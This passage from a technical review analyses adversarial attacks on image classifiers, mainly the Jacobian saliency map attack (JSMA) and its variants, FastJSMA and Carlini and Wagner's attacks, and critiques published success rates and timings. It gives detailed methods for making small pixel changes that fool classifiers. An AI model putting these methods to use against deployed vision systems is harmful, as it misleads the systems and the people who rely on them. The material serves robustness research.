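If a pixel changes slightly, the sum stays at 1, so the ten derivatives with respect to that pixel must add up to zero. Whatever the target class gains, the other classes lose in total. For every pixel this gives bᵢ = −aᵢ, and for every pair β = −α. The score becomes

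−αβ = α²

and the condition β < 0 says the same thing as α > 0. The best pair is the one with the largest positive α. Since α is the sum of two target derivatives, that pair consists of the two pixels with the largest ones. There is no need to score 306,936 pairs, because one pass through a list of 784 numbers finds the same answer.

Logits have no fixed total, so their derivatives don't have to cancel. The values 5 and 0.1 in the table above don't cancel, so they must come from logits. Wiyatno and Xu define the single-pixel map with softmax outputs and explain the move to pairs of pixels by saying that the condition on the other classes rejects too many pixels. That argument holds only for logits, because with exact softmax outputs the condition can't reject any pixel that passes the condition on the target.

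Some software mixes the two versions. In *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack* on GitHub, a commenter suspects that one library's implementation leaves out the derivatives of the non-target classes. The omission would make no difference with softmax outputs, but with logits it would produce a different attack that whitens pixels even when they raise another class's logit more than the target's.

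JSMA-F is also closer to FGSM than JSMA-Z is. The derivative of F_t equals F_t times the derivative of log F_t. The factor F_t is the same for every pixel, so ranking pixels by either derivative gives the same order. Since −log F_t is the cross-entropy loss for the target label, JSMA-F whitens the two pixels that would lower the targeted loss fastest, using the same gradient as targeted FGSM. FGSM uses the sign of every entry in that gradient, whereas JSMA-F uses the sizes to find the two best pixels and ignores the rest.

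This weakens the case for logits. A target probability of one in a billion makes all 784 derivatives tiny, but it shrinks them by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Extreme values change which pixels the attack chooses only when the derivatives are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

### What the logit score leaves out

JSMA-Z also has a weakness: its score counts every non-target class equally, however improbable the class already is. Combey and colleagues illustrate this with a network that gives its first three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 and all the others 0. The attacker wants the network to choose the second class, which only has to overtake the first. Lowering the logits of the zero-probability classes doesn't help, but each of those classes counts as much toward β as the first class does.

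The derivative of the target's log-probability shows how much each class ought to count:

∂log F_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ_{k≠t} F_k ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ

Each rival's logit has a weight equal to its probability. In a hypothetical network with ten classes and those probabilities, suppose the attack has to choose between two pairs of pixels:

| Change in logits per unit of brightening | Pair A | Pair B |
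|---|---|---|
| Target class (0.49) | +1 | +1 |
| Leading class (0.5) | −1 | +1.2 |
| Each of the eight other classes | 0 | −1 |
| β | −1 | −6.8 |
| JSMA-Z score | 1 | 6.8 |
| Change in the target's log-probability | +1.01 | −0.08 |

JSMA-Z picks pair B by a wide margin, although B raises the leading class's score more than the target's and makes the target slightly less probable. JSMA-F picks pair A. Carlini and Wagner noticed the same equal weighting and found it a little surprising that JSMA-Z works on ordinary networks at all.

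Both versions also ignore how much a pixel's value can still increase, so JSMA can rank a nearly white pixel above a black one that could contribute more to the attack. Combey and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each derivative by the amount the pixel can still increase. The flaw probably matters less on MNIST than on photographs, since most MNIST pixels are close to black or white.

Two groups have measured how many pixels each version needs to change. In the table below, "easiest" means the target label that took the fewest changes for each image, and "random" means a label drawn at random from the nine wrong ones. Every attack in the table succeeded on all its images, so no failures distort the averages.

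| Images | Target | Measured by | JSMA-Z | JSMA-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | Wiyatno and Xu | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| MNIST | Easiest | Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST | Random | Carlini and Wagner | 56 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | Wiyatno and Xu | 42.2 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | Carlini and Wagner | 58 | 110 |

On digits, both groups found that the softmax version changes fewer pixels, contrary to what Papernot and colleagues reported. One group measured a nearly threefold difference and the other only 15%, and on CIFAR-10 they disagree about which version is better. The two groups attacked different networks. Wiyatno and Xu used networks trained to reproduce another network's output probabilities, and counted only images that the network labelled correctly. So neither version is reliably better, and a JSMA result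 is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which version produced it.

### 270,000 attempts on LeNet

Papernot and colleagues began with one digit of each class and attacked it towards each of the nine other labels, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest required changing one pair of pixels, and the hardest required changing 108 pixels.

They also ran the attack on a black image to see which pixels it would whiten for each target digit. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked like those digits, which suggests that the saliency map finds pixels that matter to the class and not just quirks of the network. But a recognisable digit also suggests that the attack changed the image more than it had to. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with attacks that find adversarial examples closer to the original image, none of the results was recognisable.

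The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the MNIST training, validation and test sets. With nine targets per image, that made 270,000 attempts, all with the 14.5% cap.

| Source of the images | Success rate | Pixels changed, successes only | Pixels changed, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
| Validation set | 97.19% | 4.01% | 4.41% |
| Test set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
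| All 270,000 | 97.10% | 4.02% | 4.44% |

Successful attacks changed 32 pixels on average, which took about 16 rounds. The three sets gave nearly the same results, so the network was about as easy to fool on images it had trained on as on other images. The success rate depends on the cap but is not very sensitive to it. Papernot and colleagues chose 14.5% after trying several caps and finding that larger ones barely helped.

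This 97.10% is not directly comparable to the 89.4% that Goodfellow and colleagues obtained with FGSM on a maxout network. JSMA had to produce one particular label but could turn pixels from black to white. Any wrong label counted as a success for FGSM, but it could change each pixel by at most 0.25. The two attacks were also tested on different networks.

The average over all attempts counts each failure at the size where the attack stopped, though a successful change by the same method would have been larger. A median would have avoided this problem, because with so few failures it would be the same whether a failed attempt needed 120 pixels or 400. The two averages are also slightly inconsistent. If failures stopped at 112 pixels, the average over all attempts should be about 4.32%, not 4.44%.

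Each attempt took less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor. Building the saliency map from the Jacobian took most of the computing time, which is expected because each round scores up to 306,936 pixel pairs. Combey and colleagues report that CleverHans can produce nine adversarial digits in two seconds on a laptop with two processor cores. The pair search is therefore fast enough for an attacker to use on images this small, but it would slow down training if every image were attacked.

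Papernot and colleagues did one small experiment of that sort. They added 18,000 adversarial digits to the training set, trained LeNet again and made 9,000 new attempts. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. Both changes suggest that the network became more robust. Leaving the hardest cases out of the average would lower it, so that can't explain the rise in changed pixels. But the new network had trained on examples from the same attack, so the experiment didn't test whether it would resist a different one.

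### Easy digits, hard digits and darkening

Success varied with the starting digit and the target:

| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from | 1, 7, 9 | 0, 2, 8 |
| Aiming for | 0, 8, 9 | 1, 7 |

Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks to find out why some were harder than others. In the hard cases, the attack had to change more pixels before the network stopped predicting the original class. After that, reaching the target class took about as many pixels as in the easy cases. The researchers connect this difference with the network's greater confidence in some classes.

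This version of JSMA can only add ink, which probably also affects the results. Adding strokes to a 1 can make it look more like an 8, but turning an 8 into a 1 requires removing some. Carlini and Wagner found that their digit network already labels an all-black image a 1, which fits this explanation. Some of a class's measured robustness may therefore be due to this limit of the attack.

To rank the 90 combinations, Papernot and colleagues defined a hardness measure. They ran the attack with nine caps, from 0.3% of the pixels (one pair) to 38.3% (150 pairs), and recorded the success rate τ and the average change ε at each cap. Hardness is the area under the curve of ε against τ:

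H = ∫ ε dτ

The hardness measure uses more information than a single cap, but it is still biased because it averages the change over successful attacks only. Suppose that for one combination the success rate climbs steadily from 0 to 100% while the average change climbs from 0 to 2%. Its hardness is 1 × 1% = 1%. For a second combination, the average change climbs over the same range, but the success rate reaches only 50%. Its hardness is 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%, so the combination that is harder to attack gets the lower score. The measure is reliable only if the largest cap brings all the success rates close to 100%.

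They also looked for a way to predict hardness without running the attack. Their "adversarial distance" is the share of entries in the first saliency map that are zero, so a digit with few qualifying pairs is far from the target. Averaged over 1,000 images, it showed much the same pattern as the hardness measure. They proposed using the smallest distance over many images and targets as a measure of a network's robustness. The distance depends on how many pixel pairs JSMA could change first, but not on how much each change would affect the network's output. If every derivative became ten times larger, the network would be easier to fool with a small change, but the adversarial distance would stay the same.

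The darkening version reverses both conditions and sets the chosen pixels to 0. A pair qualifies if α < 0 and β > 0, which means that lowering the two pixels raises the target output and lowers the others. This version also succeeded on all 90 combinations with one digit per class and no cap. In a larger run of 9,000 attempts, it succeeded only 64.7% of the time, and the successful attacks changed 3.62% of the pixels on average.

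The lower average for darkening excludes the 35.3% of attempts that failed, compared with 2.9% for brightening, so it does not show that darkening is the more efficient attack. Papernot and colleagues attribute the low success rate to lost information, since removing pixels gives the network less to base any label on. The simpler fact that most of a digit image is already black may be enough to explain it, because the attack has few pixels left to darken and none where a new stroke would have to go. When Wiyatno and Xu let the softmax version aim for the easiest label, darkening succeeded on every MNIST image and changed slightly fewer pixels than brightening, 16.9 against 17.9. The shortage of bright pixels therefore seems to matter mainly when the attacker chooses a difficult target.

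CleverHans has a sign error that affects anyone using it to repeat the darkening experiment. It accepts a negative θ for darkening and searches for pairs of pixels worth darkening, but then subtracts θ from them, which brightens them.

### What a greedy search can miss

JSMA picks the pair of pixels with the highest saliency score in each round and never reverses a choice. This can lead to poor choices because, in a real network, the value of a pair depends on which other pixels are already white. It would do little harm if the network were linear in the pixels.

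Suppose the label changes once the target has gained 10 points on its rivals. Pixel pair A is worth 6 points, pair B is worth 5 and pair C is worth only 1. Whitening B switches on a hidden unit that raises C's value to 6, so B and C together gain 11 points with four pixels. The first-round saliency map doesn't include this later increase, so JSMA picks A. If A relies on the same hidden units as B, B is now worth only 1 point. The attack then picks two other pairs worth 2 points each and reaches 10 points after changing six pixels, so the adversarial example it finds is not the smallest one.

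The derivatives can also be a poor guide to the effect of changing a single pixel, because they describe small changes and JSMA moves the pixel all the way to white. In the toy AND network that Papernot and colleagues trained, the derivative with respect to the second input is close to zero at the input (1, 0), yet raising that second input to 1 turns the output from false to true. A search that ranks inputs by their derivatives would miss this change, which is the only one that works.

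Finally, a pixel changed in an early round may become unnecessary later, but JSMA leaves it white and counts it as changed. An attacker could go through the changed pixels at the end and restore any that the new label doesn't depend on. Papernot and colleagues mention that someone interested in only a few images could refine them further, but their results don't include such a step. Carlini and Wagner's later L0 attack instead starts with every pixel and discards the least useful, and it changes fewer pixels than JSMA.

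The 32 pixels are thus an upper bound on what LeNet could withstand, and probably a loose one. The 2.9% of failures are even weaker evidence of robustness, because a small adversarial example could exist for each of those images even though this search found none within 112 pixels.

### Whether people can still read the digits

If an attack turned a 3 into a real 8, the network would be right to classify it as an 8, so Papernot and colleagues had people read the altered digits. They recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

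| Images | Recognised as a digit | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Altered, below 14.29% of pixels | 95% | 90% |
| Altered, above 14.29% of pixels | not given | 71% |

The threshold of 14.29% is 112 of 784 pixels, the most that the 14.5% cap allows. Every successful example in the main experiment is therefore at or below the threshold, and the average is far below it. This is good evidence that people still read most of the attacked digits as the original digits. They didn't do so for all of them, since the share of misread digits about doubled, from 4.7% to 10%.

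Papernot and colleagues also conclude that people cannot perceive the changes. Their study doesn't support this, because they didn't ask participants whether an image looked altered. White dots on a black background are easy to see even when the digit remains legible. A computer can detect them too, since in the same experiments the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for the attacked digits than for the originals.

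The number of changed pixels is also a poor guide to what people notice. In another part of the study, participants saw digits altered with different values of θ. They read the digits about as well as the originals when the change per pixel was 0.7 or less, but their accuracy fell to about 90% at full intensity. L0 does not measure this difference in intensity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) makes a more general argument. If people judged changes by L0, a change to a given set of pixels would be either always or never visible, whatever its intensity. In the experiments, changes to very different numbers of pixels each became noticeable at their own level of intensity. So 14.29% may be a fair limit for white dots on MNIST digits, but there is no reason to expect the same percentage to hold for fainter changes or for photographs.

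People can even tell something about the target label. In an experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 participants looked at 100 altered MNIST digits and chose which digit, other than the original, each one most resembled. On 73% of the images, they chose the network's wrong label more often than chance would predict. They would still have read most of these digits correctly if the original had been an option. But the added pixels evidently contained some visible trace of the target digit, and in those cases the network's mistake was partly a response to features that people can see too.

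## Faster versions of the saliency map attack

A round of JSMA on a digit usually takes 10 backward passes, one per class, and up to 306,936 pair scores. An average successful attack on LeNet takes about 16 rounds, or about 160 backward passes and nearly five million pair scores, while FGSM needs only one backward pass. Later versions of JSMA are designed to save time by using fewer rounds or less computation per round.

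### The cost of a round

The number of backward passes grows with the number of classes, and the number of pairs to search grows with the square of the number of values in the image.

| Images | Values per image | Classes | Pairs in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 4,717,056 |
| ImageNet, at Inception v3's size | 268,203 | 1,000 | about 36 billion |

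Carlini and Wagner estimated that the pair search on a 299 × 299 colour image takes 2³⁶ operations per round, or about 69 billion, roughly twice the number of distinct pairs. They considered this much computation inherent to JSMA, and they found that the attack's success fell dramatically without the pair search. They therefore recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image without running it, so the 0% success rate doesn't measure how well Inception v3 would withstand the attack.

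JSMA can run out of memory before its running time becomes a problem. Some software stores the scores of all pairs in one table, with each pair in both orders. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that table would have 22.7 billion entries and take about 91 GB at four bytes per entry. Gao and colleagues found that JSMA could not run on ImageNet on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

These computational demands come more from the usual implementation than from the attack itself. The saliency map for one target uses only the sum of the other classes' derivatives, so they don't have to be computed separately. One backward pass from the target's logit gives every aᵢ, and one from the sum of the other logits gives every bᵢ. Two passes therefore produce the exact map, whether the network has 10 classes or 1,000.

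The pair search can be shorter too. If two other pixels both have a higher target derivative and a lower sum of other derivatives than pixel q, the best pair never includes q, because at least one of the two is not already in the pair and replacing q with it would raise the score. If the two quantities were unrelated across the 268,203 values of an Inception input, only about 25 values would remain on average, leaving about 300 pairs to score. Real derivatives are related, so the true number would differ, but an exact search does not need to score all 36 billion pairs.

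Published timings also depend heavily on the implementation. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans version of JSMA 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. They declined to publish exact running times because their FGSM code attacked many images in parallel and their JSMA code did not.

### Accepting any wrong label

The original JSMA needs a target class, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label has to guess which one is easiest or try them all. Wiyatno and Xu removed this requirement in two ways. One is a non-targeted version that reverses the saliency map for the correct class. It brightens the pair of pixels that most lowers the correct class's output while raising the others, and stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.

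In each round, the maximal version of the attack considers both brightening and darkening pixels for every class, and makes the change with the highest score. It also keeps a record of past changes so that it doesn't undo them. For an image of a digit, the first round requires calculating about 3.1 million scores, ten times as many as in the standard attack.

The table below gives averages for networks trained on another network's output probabilities. The attacks could change any number of pixels, and each succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images. The targeted and non-targeted attacks could only brighten pixels, and the targeted attack aimed for whichever label took the fewest rounds.

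| Version | Derivatives from | MNIST L0 | MNIST L2 | CIFAR-10 L0 | CIFAR-10 L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, easiest label | softmax | 17.9 | 3.23 | 15.5 | 2.16 |
| Non-targeted | softmax | 18.8 | 3.31 | 18.6 | 2.27 |
| Maximal | softmax | 14.1 | 2.93 | 19.1 | 2.27 |
| Targeted, easiest label | logits | 52.0 | 5.19 | 42.2 | 3.24 |
| Non-targeted | logits | 20.0 | 3.47 | 22.6 | 2.50 |
| Maximal | logits | 15.3 | 3.06 | 25.7 | 2.61 |

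With softmax outputs, the non-targeted attack changes one more pixel of a digit than the targeted attack. But the targeted figure is the best result from nine searches, one for each wrong label, so the non-targeted attack does almost as well with a single search. Wiyatno and Xu measure speed by the number of changed pixels and report no running times. This works for comparing attacks whose rounds take the same time, but the maximal version's rounds don't take the same time as the others'.

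When both use logits, the non-targeted attack changes 20.0 pixels on MNIST, compared with 52.0 for the targeted attack. A likely reason is that the non-targeted map gives the leading class its own factor, whereas the targeted map counts it as one of nine non-target classes.

The maximal version does best on digits but not on CIFAR-10, even though it can make every change the targeted attack can. It may waste pixels by pushing the image toward one label in one round and a different label in the next.

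### Weighting the other classes

Combey and colleagues kept the pair search and changed the score. Their weighted JSMA multiplies each rival's derivative by that rival's current probability before adding them up:

bᵢ = Σ_{k≠t} F_k ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ

In the earlier example where JSMA-Z wrongly selected pair B, the weighted β is −0.5 for pair A and +0.59 for pair B, so B no longer qualifies. A small enough change to any pair that meets the weighted conditions must raise the target's probability, which the original conditions don't guarantee.

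Combey and colleagues' Taylor version adds the correction for how far each pixel can still rise. They tested both versions on correctly labelled test images, with every wrong label as a target. The attacks could change at most 14.5% of an image's values on MNIST and 3.7% on CIFAR-10, which allows 56 rounds on either dataset. The times are for 1,000 digits attacked one at a time, each towards nine labels. The paper gives no L2 distances for these runs.

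| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST L0 | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 L0 | Time, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 | 3,964 s |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 | 3,092 s |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 | 2,797 s |

The L0 averages cover only successes, which puts the new attacks at a disadvantage because their averages include hard cases on which JSMA failed. So both are clearly better than JSMA on these networks. They are faster because they need fewer rounds, and the extra multiplications take almost no time. This advantage disappears when the attack runs on 1,000 images at once and has to wait for the slowest. All three attacks then took about 250 seconds, so batching saved far more time than the new scores did.

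Combey and colleagues measured a success rate for JSMA ten percentage points below the 97.1% that Papernot and colleagues reported with the same cap. They attribute the difference to their more accurate network, which labelled 99.49% of test digits correctly. When they trained a second network that reached only 98.94%, JSMA succeeded on 96.7% of attempts. JSMA's success rate can therefore differ by nine points between similar networks whose accuracy differs by half a point, so it is hard to tell which attack is better by comparing rates from different papers.

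The targeted experiments leave out JSMA-F, which already weights rival classes by their probabilities, and another experiment by Combey and colleagues suggests that this omission matters. They ran non-targeted attacks on a traffic-sign classifier, changing exactly 1% of the values in each image. The plain logit version succeeded on 65.9% of images, the weighted logit version on 75.4% and the plain softmax version on 75.3%. Switching to softmax outputs therefore raised the success rate about as much as weighting did, and the results were similar when 2% or 3% of the values were changed.

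Combey and colleagues also ran the non-targeted and maximal attacks, again with a 3.7% cap, on the first 1,000 test images of GTSRB, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They included Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack for comparison.

| Attack | Success | L0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 3,604 s |
| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.31% | 17.6 | 760 s |
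| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.87% | 15.9 | 660 s |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 7,470 s |
| Maximal, weighted | 99.37% | 15.5 | 6,302 s |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.6 | 260,751 s |

The weighted non-targeted attack ran 4.7 times as fast as the standard one, but most of the speedup probably comes from the software rather than from needing fewer rounds. If every failed attempt used all 56 rounds, the standard attack averaged about 14 rounds per image and the weighted attack about 11.

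The same caution applies to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took 72 times as long as non-targeted JSMA here. Carlini and Wagner reported that it was only 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA.

Combey and colleagues also used the three targeted attacks to test networks trained on adversarial digits. They trained each new network on the MNIST training set plus 20,000 adversarial digits made with either JSMA or the weighted attack.

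| Attack used for testing | Network trained on JSMA digits | Network trained on weighted-JSMA digits |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 77.94% | 77.61% |
| Weighted | 84.79% | 90.05% |
| Taylor | 85.08% | 92.01% |

The Taylor attack succeeds seven percentage points more often on the second network than on the first, but someone testing only with JSMA would conclude that the two are equally robust. They would also overestimate the robustness of both, because the Taylor attack succeeds more often than JSMA on each network.

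None of these versions solves the problem of image size. Combey and colleagues say that their attacks, like the original, don't scale to large datasets.

### FastJSMA

Gao and colleagues replaced the Jacobian with two gradients and dropped the search over pairs. Their attack, FastJSMA, is untargeted. Write f(x) for the network's outputs, N for the number of classes, c for the label the network gives the original image and k for a candidate wrong label. FastJSMA makes two altered copies of the output vector:

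- The suppression copy subtracts 1 from the entry for c and adds √N to the entry for k.
- The excitation copy subtracts 1 from the entry for c and adds 1 to every other entry.

It then computes the gradient of a loss between the real outputs and each copy. Gao and colleagues don't specify the loss. If it is half the squared error, with the copies held fixed, the two gradients are:

g⁻ = ∇f_c − √N ∇f_k

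g⁺ = ∇f_c − Σ_{j≠c} ∇f_j

Each takes one backward pass, however many classes there are. FastJSMA divides each gradient by the mean size of its entries and adds them, with the first multiplied by N:

G = N · g⁻ / mean|g⁻| + g⁺ / mean|g⁺|

The attack changes the pixels with large entries in G. A threshold removes pixels that have little effect, although Gao and colleagues give no formula for it. The factor N gives the suppression gradient ten times the weight of the excitation gradient on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times on ImageNet, where the excitation gradient can hardly affect which pixels are chosen.

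The attack picks its candidate labels using a method Gao and colleagues call class probing. It takes the most probable wrong labels, tries each as k, and returns the first changed image that the network mislabels. If all of them fail, it tries once more without a candidate. The number of candidates is meant to be √N, which gives 10 for CIFAR-100 and 32 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the setting was 10 instead of about 3, so the candidates included all nine wrong labels.

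Gao and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to JSMA's saliency computation, but elsewhere they call it an approximation, which is more accurate. JSMA multiplies two quantities and rejects pixels where either has the wrong sign, while FastJSMA adds them and rejects nothing on that basis. In an imaginary image of two pixels, with ten classes, the squared-error loss and no candidate label, the two methods can choose differently:

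| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the current class's output | −3 | −2 |
| Sum of the other derivatives | −1 | 2 |
| Non-targeted JSMA, single-pixel score | 0 | 4 |
| FastJSMA, size of the entry in G | 12.7 | 9.3 |

JSMA rejects pixel A because brightening it lowers the other classes' outputs as well, and picks B, while FastJSMA picks A. The two rankings would agree if the outputs were softmax probabilities, but then a single gradient would also give JSMA's exact ranking, so JSMA wouldn't need the full Jacobian either.

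FastJSMA may also skip JSMA's recomputation of the derivatives after each change. Gao and colleagues say that it changes one pixel per iteration, but also that it calculates gradients only twice. Their timings fit the second description. When the number of changed pixels rose from 2 to 50, the time per image rose only from about 0.32 to 0.41 milliseconds. An attack that recomputed its gradients for every pixel should have taken many times longer. If FastJSMA does choose all its pixels from one set of gradients, it is closer to FGSM's single step than to JSMA's search.

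### How good FastJSMA's results are

Gao and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network. They changed up to 8 pixels in each image from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar images but 100 classes, and up to 196 in each ImageNet image. As a baseline, they also changed pixels at random.

| Images | Attack | Success | L2 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 7.55% | 1.42 | 3 µs |
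| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 1.53 | 339 µs |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 1.57 | 11,769 µs |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 1.29 | 8,641 µs |
| CIFAR-100 | Random pixels | 15.31% | 1.44 | 3 µs |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 1.75 | 751 µs |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.87% | 1.55 | 61,166 µs |
| CIFAR-100 | Weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 1.24 | 51,065 µs |
| ImageNet | Random pixels | 2.97% | 7.78 | 8 µs |
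| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 9.19 | 7,908 µs |

FastJSMA matches the success rate of non-targeted JSMA in about 1/35 of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1/80 on CIFAR-100. Weighted JSMA succeeded more often than FastJSMA on both datasets, with a smaller L2 perturbation.

FastJSMA's match with non-targeted JSMA also depends on class probing. In one test on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 35.2% with one candidate label, more than eight points below JSMA's, and 44.7% with ten, slightly different from the 43.98% in the main results. Non-targeted JSMA had only one try per image, so the result doesn't show that FastJSMA's map is as good at picking pixels, though an attacker who cares about time may reasonably prefer ten quick tries to one slow one.

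Random changes also had one try, so their success rate is a low baseline, but it still matters for comparing datasets. FastJSMA succeeds slightly more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although its lead over random changes is smaller on CIFAR-100 (30 points, compared with 36 on CIFAR-10).

The success rates are shares of all tested images, including those the network already mislabelled. Dadalto, who published the networks that Gao and colleagues used, reports an accuracy of 79.26% for the CIFAR-100 network, so it was wrong on 20.7% of the images before any attack. Attacking random pixels had a success rate of only 15.31%, so the original mistakes cannot all have counted as successes. Gao and colleagues may have counted every changed prediction, including changes from a wrong label to the right one, or only new mistakes, in which case no attack could exceed 79.26%. Either way, their rates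 are not comparable with those of Combey and colleagues, who measured success only on correctly labelled images.

The timings suggest that only part of the speedup required an approximation. Non-targeted JSMA took 5.2 times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, with images of the same size but ten times as many classes. If its time is a fixed part plus an equal amount for each class, the fixed part is about 6,300 µs and each class adds about 550 µs. Computing the exact map from two backward passes would then take about 7,400 µs on CIFAR-100, roughly an eighth of the reported time, and FastJSMA would still be ten times faster. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the attack ran for similar numbers of rounds on both datasets.

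There was no other JSMA version to compare with on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues say that their budgets were about 0.78% of the pixels on every dataset, but 196 of 50,176 pixels is 0.39%, so the ImageNet attack had half the stated share. Its 54.89% success rate shows that a saliency attack can run on large photographs in about 8 milliseconds per image. It is much weaker evidence of how robust the network is, because a more thorough search might have fooled the network on many of the other images with the same 196-pixel budget.

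### Searches that check the loss

More recent work on attacks that change few pixels questions the saliency ranking itself. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) cites JSMA as an early greedy method but doesn't include it in its comparison of attacks. It measures how well gradients predict the effect of changing a whole pixel on the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. An attack has to push the margin below zero to succeed.

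On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, the correlation between predicted and true changes in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet networks it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. In two of those, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted benefit to the attacker raised the margin on average, which helped the correct class.

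This problem affects any attack that always picks the top-ranked pixels by gradient, however little compute the ranking takes. The measurements don't directly give JSMA's error rate, because they come from images in which a search had already changed many pixels, and they concern the margin instead of JSMA's saliency score. But JSMA relies on the same kind of prediction, because it also uses derivatives to choose pixels and then changes them by the full amount.

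The paper's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, uses the gradient only to suggest changes. It changes a fixed number of pixels and in each step swaps some of them for others, choosing at random but favouring pixels with high gradient scores. It keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. Without that check, the attack failed on an additional 9.1 to 29.2% of the images. Unlike JSMA, the search can also restore a pixel it changed earlier.

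Each step takes one forward and one backward pass and does not search over pairs. But the full attack runs for 10,000 steps, so it uses far more computation on an image than JSMA does in its few dozen rounds on a digit.

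## Carlini and Wagner's comparison of 2016

Neither FGSM nor JSMA searches for the smallest change that would produce an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner measured how much smaller the change could be with a slower search. They wrote one attack for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ distances (CW-L0, CW-L2 and CW-L∞) and ran them on the same networks as the older attacks. They designed the new attacks mainly to test defensive distillation, a way of training networks to resist adversarial examples, but first measured all the attacks on ordinary networks.

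### Images, targets and scoring

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. Their MNIST network was 99.5% accurate and their CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate. For ImageNet, they used Inception v3 and 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly.

Every attack except DeepFool had to produce a particular wrong label, which was either random, the easiest to reach or the hardest. To find the easiest and hardest labels, Carlini and Wagner attacked each small image towards all nine wrong labels and kept the ones that took the smallest and largest changes. On ImageNet they tried only 100 of the 999 wrong labels, so the true easiest and hardest labels may be outside the sample. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015), accepts any wrong label and appears only in the easiest-target results.

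Any single value of ε for FGSM would be too small for some images and needlessly large for others. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest ε that produced the target label on each image, which turns FGSM into a minimum-distance attack. The search varies only the length of the step, because the direction comes from the gradient at the original image. They ran a similar search for iterative gradient sign and used a faster version of the CleverHans code for JSMA.

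Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful if it reached the target label, however much it changed the image. A failure therefore means that the method could not reach that label at any perturbation size.

Carlini and Wagner score each attack using the distance metric it was designed for. Their results compare FGSM with other L∞ attacks and JSMA with other L0 attacks, but can't be used to rank FGSM against JSMA.

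### Trading size against success

The three new attacks share one idea. An attacker wants a small change and also wants the target label, so CW-L2 adds the two goals together and minimises the sum:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit, or zero if the target's logit is already the highest. If the target's logit is 1 and the highest other logit is 8, f is 7. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target label. If c is too small, the search stays near the original image and never reaches the target. With too large a c, it reaches the target quickly but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that still lets the search reach the target.

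The choice of f matters because the target's logit and its probability change differently as the image moves from the original to the adversarial example. On 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the logit rises almost linearly along this path, with a correlation above 0.9. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. If f is built on the probability, its gradient is tiny at the original image, so c has to be enormous to move the search at all. For one such objective, c averaged about a million. Once the search leaves the flat part, the gradient grows and the huge c makes f outweigh the size term. A logit-based f changes at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c can suit the whole search.

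The new attacks also avoid clipping during the search by expressing each pixel as (tanh w + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w. At the end they round each pixel to a value that an 8-bit file can store. If rounding undoes the attack, a further search adjusts pixels one at a time until the classifier outputs the target label again.

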